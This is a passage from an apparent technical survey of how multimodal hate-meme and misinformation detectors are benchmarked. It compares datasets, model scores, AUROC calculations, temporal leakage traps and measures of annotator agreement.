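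Two other datasets each focus on one kind of target. Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues (2022) built MAMI for a competition on misogynous memes, described in *SemEval-2022 Task 5*, and PrideMM covers memes about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both and reports 1,000 test memes for MAMI and 507 for PrideMM, with hateful and harmless memes in roughly equal numbers. GOAT-Bench is broader. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) describes it as a curated collection of more than 6,000 memes for five tasks.

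| Set | Source | Size | Labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHS150K | Twitter, 2018–2019 | 150,000 tweets | Not hateful, or one of five kinds of attack | Every tweet contains a listed term, so it can't test hate in other words |
| HarMeme | Google Images, Instagram | 3,544 memes | Degree of harm; target | One topic; broad idea of harm; Trump's face predicts the label |
| MAMI | Twitter, Reddit | 11,000 memes | Misogynous or not; four types of misogyny | One target group |
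| PrideMM | Facebook, Twitter, Reddit | 5,063 memes | Hate, target, stance, humour | One movement; small test set |
| GOAT-Bench | Curated collection | Over 6,000 memes | Hateful, misogynous, offensive, sarcastic, harmful | An average over five tasks can hide failure on one |

MAMI may also be easier than its subject suggests, since *Read as You See* (2025) notes that misogynous memes tend to be more explicit in words and pictures than other harmful memes. Most of these sets also leave out the post that accompanied each meme. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) includes a meme that its researchers labelled hateful only because of the accompanying post, so a model shown the meme alone would have no basis for that label.

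Sets of hateful videos are smaller. *MM-HSD* (2025) uses HateMM, which has 1,083 videos from the video site BitChute. Of these, 431 are hateful, so always answering "not hateful" gives an accuracy of 0.602. The videos total 43 hours and run from a few seconds to more than an hour. A model may have to follow speech, pictures and on-screen text, and the hateful part can be a small fraction of the video. Another set, MultiHateClip, covers English and Chinese videos from YouTube and Bilibili.

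### General-purpose models on HarMeme

Sharma and Patil tested four general-purpose MLLMs on HarMeme's 354 test memes. They chose the strongest version of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi from the April 2026 ranking on MMMU-Pro, a general test of questions about images. Each model received the picture and text of each meme, with no labelled examples. GPT-5.5 ran at medium reasoning effort and the others at high.

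Sharma and Patil did this to find out whether specialised classifiers are still worth building. Their own classifier, MemePIVOT, uses CLIP, a pair of encoders that convert images and text into comparable vectors, and leaves CLIP unchanged. It is not an MLLM and can't explain its answers. One part of MemePIVOT processes the meme as a whole. Another matches individual words to patches of the picture and can leave irrelevant words and patches unmatched. A third combines the two predictions according to their confidence scores. They trained MemePIVOT on HarMeme's 3,013 training memes.

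The test set has 124 harmful and 230 harmless memes. For most systems, the meme counts in the table are calculated from the published accuracy and either the AUROC or F1.

| System | Trained on HarMeme | Accuracy | AUROC | Harmful memes caught (of 124) | Harmless memes flagged (of 230) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 0.788 | 0.778 | 92 | 43 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 0.695 | 0.607 | 39 | 23 |
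| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 0.684 | 0.584 | 31 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | No | 0.618 | 0.520 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Always "harmless" | No | 0.650 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Visual BERT, 2021 (history) | Yes | 0.814 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Yes | 0.833 | 0.901 | 107 | 42 |
| MemePIVOT | Yes | 0.880 | 0.929 | About 109 | About 27 |
| Human experts, 2021 | – | 0.907 | – | – | – |

Only Claude Opus 4.6 clearly beats the rule that always answers "harmless". GPT-5.5 gets 16 more memes right than the rule and Gemini 3.1 Pro 12 more, margins that could partly be luck with so few memes. Kimi K2.6 does worse than the rule. (Its accuracy doesn't correspond to a whole number of memes out of 354, so some of its answers were probably missing or unusable.)

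Even Opus is less accurate than the fine-tuned Visual BERT that Pramanick and colleagues tested in 2021. After fine-tuning, the open MLLM Qwen2.5-VL caught 15 more harmful memes than Opus, with about the same number of false alarms. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee such a gain, since the older LLaVA-1.5 caught only 37 harmful memes after the same kind of training.

#### Comparing the AUROC scores

The AUROC column makes MemePIVOT's lead over the general-purpose models look bigger than it is. MemePIVOT gives each meme a graded score, but the four zero-shot models only answered 0 or 1. Let r be the share of harmful memes that a model flags and s the share of harmless memes that it leaves alone. For a random pair of one harmful and one harmless meme, the model ranks the pair correctly with probability rs. It gives both memes the same answer with probability r(1 − s) + (1 − r)s, and those ties count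 half. So

AUROC = rs + ½[r(1 − s) + (1 − r)s] = (r + s) / 2

This is the average of the recall on the two classes. For Opus, r is 92/124 (0.742) and s is 187/230 (0.813), which average to the published 0.778. The published figures for GPT-5.5 and Gemini also correspond to whole numbers of memes, which is good evidence that Sharma and Patil calculated AUROC this way.

MemePIVOT's accuracy and F1 imply that r and s are both about 0.88. It therefore still has a substantial lead over Opus, but the like-for-like comparison is 0.88 against 0.78 rather than 0.93 against 0.78.

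The 0-or-1 format leaves more uncertainty about the other models. GPT-5.5's answers are compatible with a graded AUROC anywhere from 0.28 to 0.93. It might rank memes badly, or it might rank them well but set its cut-off for "harmful" too high. In the second case, an operator could fix much of the problem by lowering the cut-off. Asking for a score from 0 to 100 would have shown which was the case.

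#### What counted as harmful

The prompt may explain much of the low scores. Sharma and Patil defined harmful content, almost circularly, as content that "causes harm or has the potential to cause harm", including content that may relate to COVID-19 and that targets individuals, groups or society. Pramanick and colleagues gave their annotators a much more specific definition of harm that included defamation, emotional disturbance and damage to someone's public image. Their guidelines also count mocking or ridiculing a person as a subtle form of harm.

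The prompt does not specify that a joke about a politician might count as harmful. GPT-5.5 flagged 62 memes in total and Gemini flagged 50, while the reference labels mark 124 as harmful. Models that applied a narrower definition of harm than the annotators did would flag fewer memes even if they understood every one. The annotators considered 103 of the 124 only partially harmful, and a narrower definition would presumably exclude those.

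Human annotators also found the definition hard to apply. In a practice round on 200 memes, agreement between HarMeme's annotators was only about 0.3 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It rose to about 0.7 in the final round, but the annotators had guidelines and practice that the zero-shot models did not.

A fine-tuned model can learn these conventions from the training memes, along with accidental patterns such as Trump's face. Its lead over a zero-shot model therefore combines better recognition of harm with better knowledge of what these annotators counted as harmful. Running the same four models with the annotators' guidelines in the prompt would show how much of the lead is due to each. The vague definition can't be the whole explanation, since Opus did far better than the others with the same prompt, but Opus's default criteria for harm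 may just happen to be closer to HarMeme's.

All four models now have successors, so the scores describe the models of spring 2026 and not the best available today.

#### Tokens per meme

Dividing Sharma and Patil's totals by the 354 memes gives the following averages.

| Model | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total per meme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 237 | 34 | 271 |
| GPT-5.5 | 196 | 115 | 311 |
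| Kimi K2.6 | 224 | 845 | 1,069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 974 | 409 | 1,384 |

The token counts include any reasoning before the final digit. Opus was the most accurate of the four models and wrote the fewest tokens, while Kimi was the least accurate and wrote the most. Across these four, more reasoning wasn't associated with higher accuracy, though it may still help a given model.

Sharma and Patil conclude that such models are too expensive for moderation at internet scale. A classifier like MemePIVOT is much cheaper to run, since they trained it on a single modest graphics card. But Meta already uses large language models at scale, and token counts don't show that the larger models are too expensive, because the cost also depends on prices and on how many posts a platform sends to the model.

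### Fine-tuning an MLLM

Researchers can also fine-tune an MLLM, and it can still explain its decisions afterward. Some train the model to write an explanation before the label, hoping the explanation will lead it to a better answer.

Xu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on Hateful Memes, MAMI and PrideMM. In all six comparisons, the model trained to explain a meme before labeling it was less accurate than the one trained on labels alone. The researchers suspect that learning two tasks at once makes the model worse at both.

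Their own method, ProKDA (September 2026), teaches the tasks one after the other. Before training starts, GPT-4o receives each training meme together with its correct label and the group it attacks. It writes one or two Wikipedia searches, for example on a historical event that the meme alludes to. It then uses the results to explain what the text conveys, what the picture conveys, and what they mean together. Training has three stages:

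1. The model learns to write these explanations.
2. The model learns to answer only yes or no to whether a meme is hateful.
3. The model practises on the training memes it is unsure about. For the larger model, these are memes on which neither answer gets a probability of at least 0.6. The researchers use direct preference optimisation, which presents a right and a wrong answer to the same question and makes the right one more likely relative to the wrong one.

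The table gives accuracy for the larger model, which has about seven billion parameters.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.634 | 0.563 | 0.582 |
| Trained to explain, then label | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.765 |
| Trained on labels alone | 0.756 | 0.789 | 0.777 |
| ProKDA | 0.835 | 0.831 | 0.803 |

On Hateful Memes, most of ProKDA's advantage over training on labels alone comes from the background knowledge. Adding the first stage to the second raised accuracy from 0.756 to 0.819, and adding the third raised it to 0.835. The gain on PrideMM is much smaller, at under three points on 507 memes, and could be partly due to chance.

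The explanations also improved. Three master's students with experience labelling hateful memes rated them from 1 to 5. Average soundness rose from 2.14 for the original model to 3.67 for ProKDA, and average persuasiveness rose from 2.39 to 4.06.

The zero-shot scores are a weak baseline, however, because Xu and colleagues asked "Is it hateful?" without defining the word, even on MAMI, whose reference labels are about misogyny. Some of the gain from any kind of training therefore comes from the model learning what the labels mean. The researchers also left out closed models such as OpenAI's, because safety filters might block the worst memes, so the study doesn't show how ProKDA compares with the strongest general-purpose models.

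The scores that Xu and colleagues collected from earlier papers, together with those from 2020, show how far results on Hateful Memes have moved.

| Year | System | Training on labelled memes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (history) | BERT, text only | Yes | 0.628 |
| 2020 (history) | Visual BERT | Yes | 0.695 |
| 2024 (history) | ExplainHM | Yes | 0.756 |
| 2025 | RA-HMD, 7 billion parameters | Yes | 0.808 |
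| 2026 | ALARM, 72 billion parameters | No | 0.758 |
| 2026 | ProKDA, 7 billion parameters | Yes | 0.835 |
| 2020 | Trained annotators | – | 0.847 |

ALARM uses a model about ten times as large as ProKDA's and improves its answers without labelled memes, but it scores almost eight points lower than ProKDA. ProKDA scores about one point below the annotators, a difference of 12 memes in 1,000, which is too small to mean much. The test therefore no longer shows a clear gap between the best fine-tuned models and trained people.

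ProKDA still fails on some memes. One shows two people with intellectual disabilities in a kitchen, with text about making vegetable soup. Recognizing the insult requires a model to detect the disability in the picture and connect it with "vegetable" as a term of abuse. ProKDA treated the meme as an ordinary kitchen scene.

Fine-tuned models also lose much of their advantage when tested on memes from a different dataset. Sharma and Patil trained MemePIVOT and three other classifiers on PrideMM's hate labels and then tested them on Hateful Memes. MemePIVOT did best, but its accuracy was 0.611, compared with 0.769 on PrideMM's test memes. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.634 on Hateful Memes with no training on memes and only the bare question as a prompt.

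This matters more on a platform than in a benchmark, because a benchmark's test memes usually come from the same collection as its training memes. Zhu pointed out in 2020 that new memes can appear every few days or weeks. A classifier trained on last year's posts may soon perform as MemePIVOT did on Hateful Memes, while its published score still reflects its performance on memes like those in its training data.

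## Testing on misinformation

Detecting misinformation differs from detecting hate because a false post can look exactly like a true one. Judging a hateful meme requires understanding the post and some knowledge of the world. Judging the Millbrook post also requires knowing where the flood photograph came from, which the post doesn't show. A model might have memorized the photograph during training, or it might find an earlier copy online. It might also label the post correctly only because the misleading posts in the test set share some accidental feature. All of these would raise the model's score, but only some would work on a new post.

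### Types of misinformation

Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation*, distinguish 25 ways a picture and a text can mislead together. They merged earlier taxonomies, then revised the result while labelling real posts from X that carried a Community Note, a correction that other users write and rate. The table shows five broad types that test sets often cover. The edited and AI-generated examples come from *MMFakeBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), and the others from Borenstein and colleagues.

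| Type | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | "The Washington Wizards haven't won a playoff series since 1979!", with a picture making the same claim | The team's results (it beat Atlanta in 2017) |
| Out-of-context image | "Yemen is READY!", posted in 2025 with a picture of a 2023 military parade | An earlier copy of the picture |
| Edited image | A photograph of Donald Trump with a swollen neck | The original, or visible traces of editing |
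| AI-generated image | A true caption about boats on the Thames, with a generated picture of the Queen's face in the river | Common sense here, but the picture's origin if the scene is plausible |
| Mismatch of image and text | A post that DeepSeek is banned on "ALL" Apple and Google devices, above a headline about app stores in Italy and other countries | Only the post |

Only the last example is certain to be solvable from the post alone.

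To find out how common each type is, Borenstein and colleagues had an open MLLM, Qwen 3.5, label 26,979 posts in seven languages, dating from January 2021 to January 2026. The model also read each post's Community Note, so it was sorting known misinformation rather than detecting it. The largest group, with more than 7,000 posts, was "slanted" content, in which the image gives a distorted impression of the truth. This group includes the DeepSeek post and earthquake forecasts illustrated with pseudoscientific maps. The next largest groups were decorative images, which play no part in the deception, and mismatches, in which the image shows a different person, place, time or event from the one claimed.

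Fake images and manipulated images were about equally common. Among the fakes, AI-generated images were about as common as forgeries such as invented documents. The most common manipulation was changing the words in an image.

The mix of cases depends on who collects them. In 3,629 cases from professional fact-checkers, mismatches were by far the largest group. However, the researchers excluded decorative images, and the cases date from 2022 and 2023, before AI-generated pictures became so common. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) found in *VeriTaS* that more than a quarter of fact-checked claims included AI-generated media by the end of 2025.

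The counts from X are also rough. Two of the researchers chose the same broad mechanism for only 65% of a sample of posts, and the model agreed with them on 49%. When they instead reviewed the model's labels, they judged 79% acceptable. Because users decide which posts get a note, the counts cover only the misinformation that people noticed.

### How the test sets are made

Professional fact-checking is slow, so the makers of large test sets usually get their labels in some cheaper way.

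**Fakeddit** consists of posts from 22 sections of Reddit (subreddits). Each post gets its label from the subreddit it appeared in, and nobody checks the posts individually. The "manipulated content" label, for instance, covers pictures from a subreddit where people edit photographs for fun, so a model that correctly recognises a harmless joke can be marked wrong. To find edited images for Liu and colleagues' own dataset, ten volunteers went through 7,693 posts with this label and picked 550 that misrepresented facts. The others include edits that only change how a picture looks. Liu and colleagues needed only 550 images, so these figures don't show how many of the posts are misleading.

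NewsCLIPpings contains real news captions that a program has paired with the wrong news photographs, choosing ones with a similar meaning, the same person or a similar scene. Because the pairing is automatic, the dataset could reach 988,000 pairs, by Rothermel and colleagues' count, and there is no doubt about which photographs are wrong. But nobody chose these pairs to deceive. If a caption about a minister's speech today appears with a photograph of the same minister last year, the dataset labels the pair as misinformation, although newspapers routinely use archive photographs this way.

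**MMFakeBench** combines several sources in 11,000 pairs of images and texts.

| Category | Pairs | How Liu and colleagues made them |
|---|---|---|
| False text | 3,300 | Rumours from fact-checking sites, altered Wikipedia sentences and rumours written by ChatGPT, each with a real or AI-generated picture that seems to support it |
| False image | 1,100 | True captions with edited pictures from Fakeddit or AI-generated ones |
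| Mismatch | 3,300 | Pairs from NewsCLIPpings, and pairs with a changed word or a changed part of the picture |
| Real | 3,300 | News photographs, everyday photographs and Fakeddit posts, with their true captions |

The real pairs all come from collections of ordinary pictures, while many of the false texts are paired with AI-generated pictures. A model that recognises generated pictures well can therefore flag many false claims without checking them. The set also has no category for slanted content, the largest group on X. Because 70% of the pairs are misinformation, a rule that flags every pair has an accuracy of 0.70.

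**OmniFake** combines human-made and AI-generated misinformation in one dataset. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built it for *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media* because platforms don't know in advance which kind of misinformation a post contains. The current version has 98,592 image-text pairs, of which 49,034 are real and 24,726 are misleading posts from Fakeddit. Li and colleagues made the other 24,832 by altering real posts with AI tools, which they used to swap faces, change a person's age or expression, replace objects, generate whole pictures or rewrite headlines.

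The human-made cases are labelled using Fakeddit's method. The AI-generated categories have a different weakness, because they are based on how a post was made, not whether it misleads anyone. A portrait edited with AI to make someone look older counts as fake even if the caption is accurate.

### Judging from the post alone

In the simplest procedure, the model sees the post and gives a verdict without a search tool. On MMFakeBench's 10,000 test pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4V separated misinformation from real pairs with an accuracy of 0.76, not far above the 0.70 for flagging every pair. Its macro-F1 was 0.74, compared with 0.41 for flagging every pair. When it had to choose among the four categories, its macro-F1 fell to 0.49. These results are from 2024 and are no longer a good measure of what models can do.

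People did worse, with an accuracy of 0.57 at separating misinformation from real pairs when Liu and colleagues gave 80 participants 50 pairs each. Low scores by both people and models are to be expected if many of the posts don't contain the answer.

On OmniFake's five categories, GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 0.45 and Google's Gemini 2.5 had 0.43. A small MLLM that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on OmniFake reached 0.82. When they tested it on 100 newly collected news items, its accuracy dropped from 0.83 to 0.52. With only 100 items, the margin of error is about ten points, which is too large to tell whether this detector is better than two older ones that scored 0.48 and 0.47. But chance can't explain the 31-point drop. The model had apparently learned much more about how OmniFake was made than about how to recognise misinformation.

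### Design choices that fail silently

A much larger study suggests that this problem is general. In *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, Sharma and Patil (2026) ran 3,375 experiments on trained detectors rather than MLLMs. Each detector has an image encoder and a text encoder, which the researchers left unchanged, and a small classifier that they trained on the encoders' output.

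They combined five image encoders, five text encoders, three ways of joining image and text, and three classifiers into 225 designs. They trained and tested every design on MMFakeBench and two other datasets, MiRAGeNews (AI-generated news) and VLDBench (disinformation in news articles), for a total of 675 experiments. In another 1,350 experiments, they removed the image or the text, and in the last 1,350, they tested each trained detector on the two datasets it hadn't been trained on.

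When training and test items came from the same set, the choice of image encoder mattered most. The best and worst image encoders differed by about 7.5 points of macro-precision, which is precision averaged over the classes. Classifiers differed by about five points, and text encoders and methods of combining image and text by about two each. The best image encoder was SigLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Joining the image and text vectors before classification ("early fusion") scored 76.0%, compared with 74.2% for combining two separate predictions.

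Most of these advantages shrank or vanished on an unfamiliar dataset. SigLIP's lead over the second-best encoder, CLIP, fell from 1.8 points to a statistically insignificant 0.2, and early fusion's lead fell from 1.8 points to 0.7. The table gives the average AUROC of all 225 designs.

| Trained on | Tested on MMFakeBench | Tested on MiRAGeNews | Tested on VLDBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
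| MiRAGeNews | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| VLDBench | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

Detectors trained on MiRAGeNews performed excellently on that dataset but no better than chance on VLDBench. Sharma and Patil studied when design choices "fail silently", and this is their clearest example. The detector still labels every post, and the operator can't tell from its original test score that the labels have become worthless.

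The sets also differ in what counts as misinformation. A detector of AI-generated pictures is useful on MiRAGeNews but little help when the picture is an ordinary press photograph. More training doesn't necessarily solve this. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an existing detector, HAMMER, on 1,000 examples from MMFakeBench. Its score there rose from 44 to 72, but its score on the set it was originally trained for fell from 83 to 63.

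### Letting the model look things up

When judging a post requires information outside it, one remedy is to give the model access to other sources. Liu and colleagues' MMD-Agent procedure has the model check the text, for which it can consult Wikipedia, then the image, then whether the two fit together. This raised the four-category macro-F1 of the open model LLaVA-1.6 (34 billion parameters) from 0.26 to 0.50, but increased the time per post from six seconds to 49.

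Much of the gain came from splitting up the task, but the Wikipedia lookup helped with false texts, which require outside facts to identify. Without the lookup, the F1 for false texts dropped from 0.38 to 0.18, while no other category lost more than 0.03.

#### MERIT step by step

Shopnil, Duwal and colleagues (2025), in *MERIT*, replaced Wikipedia with a web search. Their system makes repeated calls to a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, and needs no training. It has four stages:

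1. **Visual verification.** The model looks for signs that the image is AI-generated or manipulated, such as extra fingers, impossible shadows or objects that don't belong in the scene. It returns a yes or no and a confidence score.
2. **Relevancy assessment.** The model decides whether the image shows the specific subject of the headline. The answer is "true", "partial" or "false", again with a confidence score.
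3. **Claim verification.** The model writes three search queries, reads up to five results for each, and answers its own questions with citations. It does this three times, using what it has learned to write the next queries. It reads only the titles, addresses and short extracts that the search engine returns, not the full pages.
4. **Final judgment.** The model applies fixed rules. A post is misinformation if the search contradicts the headline, if the image is AI-generated with a confidence above 0.6, or if the image shows the wrong thing. A partial match passes only with a confidence of at least 0.7.

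For example, one headline dates the signing of the United Nations Charter to April 26, 1945. The first round of queries covers when the signing took place and returns the correct date, June 26. The second covers the ceremony in San Francisco and the difference between the two dates, and the third covers who signed the charter and when countries ratified it.

The fourth stage, which flags AI-generated pictures, suits MMFakeBench because such pictures are always part of a misleading pair in that benchmark. On a platform, it would also flag an accurate article with an AI-generated illustration.

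#### MERIT's scores

Shopnil and colleagues report an F1 of 81.65% on MMFakeBench's 1,000 validation pairs and compare it with 74.0% for GPT-4V using MMD-Agent. This comparison is misleading because the first figure is the F1 for the misinformation class and the second is a macro-F1. The table gives both measures for all the systems. The GPT-4V recalls and class F1 scores, and the macro-F1 scores of the GPT-4o mini systems, are calculated from other published figures.

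| System | Model | Misinformation caught | Real pairs left alone | F1 (misinformation) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | – | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Single prompt | GPT-4V | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| MMD-Agent | GPT-4V | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| MMD-Agent | GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| MERIT | GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Measured in the same way, MERIT doesn't beat GPT-4V, but it comes close with a much cheaper model. It costs about 1.6 cents per post, and Shopnil and colleagues estimate that running it on GPT-4V would cost 33 times as much. F1 for the misinformation class is a poor measure here, since flagging everything scores slightly higher than MERIT. The researchers found this themselves when they tested a version that skips the first three stages, which flagged 97% of the real pairs and still had a higher F1 than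 the full system.

The fairest evidence comes from comparing MERIT and MMD-Agent on the same model, GPT-4o mini. MERIT got 751 of the 1,000 pairs right and MMD-Agent got 725. MERIT caught 43 more pieces of misinformation but wrongly flagged 17 more real pairs. Average recall over the two classes was almost identical, at 0.724 for MERIT and 0.722 for MMD-Agent, so much of the difference comes from MERIT flagging more pairs. MERIT probably also separates the two classes better, because its AUROC was 0.78 and MMD-Agent's was 0.72.

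Shopnil and colleagues attribute the gain to MERIT's design, but part of it may come from a prompt that GPT-4o mini would answer. The model refused to analyse the image in 93% of MMD-Agent's visual checks, and MERIT's lead was largest on false images, where it caught 92% and MMD-Agent caught 74%.

Removing MERIT's stages one at a time shows what each contributes. Without visual verification, the system caught only 56% of false images. Without the relevancy stage, it caught 56% of mismatches instead of 70%. Without the web search, it caught 47 fewer of the 300 false texts but also wrongly flagged 32 fewer of the 300 real pairs.

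#### What went wrong in 249 cases

MERIT's 249 errors consist of 103 false alarms and 146 misses. The paper refers to three failure modes but clearly describes only two, both of which produce false alarms.

The more common cause of false alarms is a loose fit between picture and headline, which accounts for 61% of them. News sites often use stock photographs or pictures that don't show the exact event. MERIT flagged a genuine article about a beached whale because the picture showed a whale but didn't confirm the location in the headline.

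A system can also wrongly flag a true event that left few traces online. MERIT flagged a real report of Northwestern University's victory in the Gator Bowl, an American football game, because its search found little about the win and it treated that lack of evidence as a sign that the claim was false.

A third weakness seems to be detecting mismatches of image and text, which made up 91 of the 146 misses, based on the published detection rates. Another 47 were false texts and only eight were false images. An out-of-context post often contains nothing suspicious. MERIT also searches only from the headline and never looks for earlier copies of the picture, which is what a person would do with the Millbrook post.

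### Two traps of time

Both procedures can give inflated scores, because the reference labels usually come from articles that are on the web.

The first trap is that a model's training data may already include a test claim and its verdict, if the claim is older than the training cutoff. Rothermel and colleagues tested for this with VeriTaS, a benchmark of 25,000 claims, some with images or videos and some with text alone, that 104 fact-checking organisations have reviewed. They add new claims every quarter. Models rate each claim from −1 (false or misleading) to +1 (sound), and the score is the average squared error. Always answering 0, for "not enough information", gives an average of about 1, while a single confident answer in the wrong direction gives a squared error of 4.

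When the models had no search tool, their average error rose from about 0.6 on claims from before their training data ended to more than 0.8 on later ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7. The increase also appeared in claims without pictures or videos, so the growing share of video can't explain it. Any fixed test set has this problem as new models are trained on more recent data. For example, a 2026 model may well have seen the rumours in MMFakeBench, along with articles debunking them.

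The second trap is that if a claim's label came from a fact-check, a search for the claim may return that same fact-check, and the model only has to copy the verdict. This is a good way for a platform to deal with an old rumour, but a new rumour has no fact-check in its first hours, when a correct verdict would be most useful.

MMFakeBench is open to this kind of leakage because some of its false texts come from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and GossipCop. Others are altered Wikipedia sentences, and a search may return the originals. Shopnil and colleagues describe no filter for fact-checking pages or dates, so some of MERIT's correct answers may have been copied from search results. The effect on its overall score is probably limited, because web search helped it catch only 47 more of 300 false texts.

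VeriTaS guards against the second trap by requiring testers to exclude any source published after the claim. This is stricter than blocking fact-checking sites, because it also removes news stories that repeat a verdict. Some later information can still get through, since a website can update a page and keep the old date. But the rule puts the model in nearly the same position as a moderator who sees a claim on its first day.

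### Recent models with and without a search

The most recent comparison uses 1,000 VeriTaS claims from the first quarter of 2026, all later than the training data of the models tested. Half of the claims are true. Fact-checkers rarely review true claims, so language models wrote most of the true ones by using fact-checks to correct false claims.

The table gives each model's error (lower is better) and its accuracy when the ratings are grouped into "false or misleading", "unsure" and "sound".

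| Model | Error, no search | Error, search | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 3.5 (open) | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 (open) | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
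| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Searching more than halved the error of Claude Opus 4.6. A model would get an error of 0.18 by confidently reversing one verdict in 22 and getting the others exactly right. Rothermel and colleagues consider 0.1 acceptable for automatic fact-checking, and no model reached it. GPT-4o's error didn't fall at all, so access to a search engine doesn't help much if the model can't make good use of the results. The leading models in the table now have successors.

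Without a search, Opus had the lowest error but was right much less often than Gemini 3 Flash, probably because it was more cautious. An answer near 0 counts as wrong for accuracy but adds little squared error, while a confident mistake adds a lot. A platform that can pass doubtful posts to human reviewers might prefer Opus, while one that needs an immediate verdict on every post might prefer Gemini 3 Flash.

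Most models were also too suspicious. Without a search, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of only 0.05 on false or misleading claims but 1.21 on sound ones, equivalent to confidently rejecting 30% of them. A plausible explanation is that the model treats unfamiliar events as invented. Searching reduced its error on sound claims to 0.64. Opus with a search had similar errors on sound claims (0.16) and on false or misleading ones (0.20).

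Claims with images were not especially hard once the models could search. Opus had an error of 0.13 on them, compared with 0.20 on text-only claims and 0.21 on claims with videos. Video claims were the hardest for most models. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) is a separate benchmark for checking video claims with search.

These results also raise doubts about elaborate pipelines. Rothermel and colleagues ran three of the models in DEFAME, a specialised fact-checking system, and got worse results than when they gave the same models only a search tool. Opus had an error of 0.28 with DEFAME and 0.18 with the search tool. The difference may come from how DEFAME searches, and each figure comes from a single run. But fixed steps that help a small model like GPT-4o mini may hinder a stronger one. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a model to use verification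 tools.

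## Deciding which answers are right

A test score measures how often a model agrees with the reference labels, so mistakes in the labels distort the score. Fact-checkers can settle many false claims with evidence, but whether a meme is judged hateful depends more on who is asked and what they know.

### Where reference labels come from

Crowd workers, who do short tasks online for pay, are a cheap source of human labels, such as those in MMHS150K, the set of tweets with pictures. For *Deciphering Implicit Hate*, Botelho, Vidgen and Hale (2021) had more experienced annotators relabel 5,000 of those tweets after at least four weeks of training. Two people labelled each tweet. They disagreed about the category, the role of the picture or how explicit the hate was in 51% of cases, which a PhD student who studied hate then reviewed, so one person made the final decision on about half the tweets.

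A platform's own moderation decisions can serve as reference labels, and they are free and plentiful. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) draws on 195,373 TikTok posts about a 2024 German state election, 18,842 of which TikTok had removed. But a removal doesn't show which rule a post broke, and a post may still be up only because nobody checked it. Bluesky's moderation, for example, caught 12% of the violations in the random sample that Majumdar and colleagues labelled. If they had used Bluesky's decisions as reference labels, a model that flagged exactly the true violations would have had a precision of 0.12.

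Language models are the newest source of labels, usually with people checking some of their work.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually check human labels by having several people label the same posts. The simplest measure is the share of posts that get the same label from both annotators, but it can be high by chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 posts:

| | B: harmful | B: harmless |
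|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 6 | 4 |
| A: harmless | 4 | 86 |

They agree on 92 posts. But each calls 10% of the posts harmful, so if they had assigned those labels at random, they would still have agreed on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far the annotators got from chance agreement (p_e) towards perfect agreement, where p_o is the agreement observed:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

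Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance. Fleiss' kappa extends it to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels.

Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal when nearly all items belong to one class. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) studied AI-generated images in which animals or toys stand in for people in hateful scenes. The first two annotators agreed on 96.0% of 13,124 images, but alpha was only 0.562. About 95% of their labels were "hateful", so two labels picked at random would have matched 91% of the time.

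Agreement varies widely between datasets. The table gives kappa values from Botelho and colleagues, *AHA-Memes*, and *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026). The last of these uses memes from EXIST, a series of competitions on detecting sexism.

| Posts | Question | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MMHS150K, crowd workers | Hate | 0.15 |
| 5,000 of those tweets, trained annotators | Hate | 0.40 |
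| EXIST memes, six annotators each | Sexist or not | 0.28 |
| EXIST memes | Intention of the meme | 0.19 |
| EXIST memes | Misogyny and non-sexual violence | 0.10 |
| Arabic memes in *AHA-Memes* | Hateful or not | 0.91 |
| Arabic memes in *AHA-Memes* | Type of attack | 0.75 |

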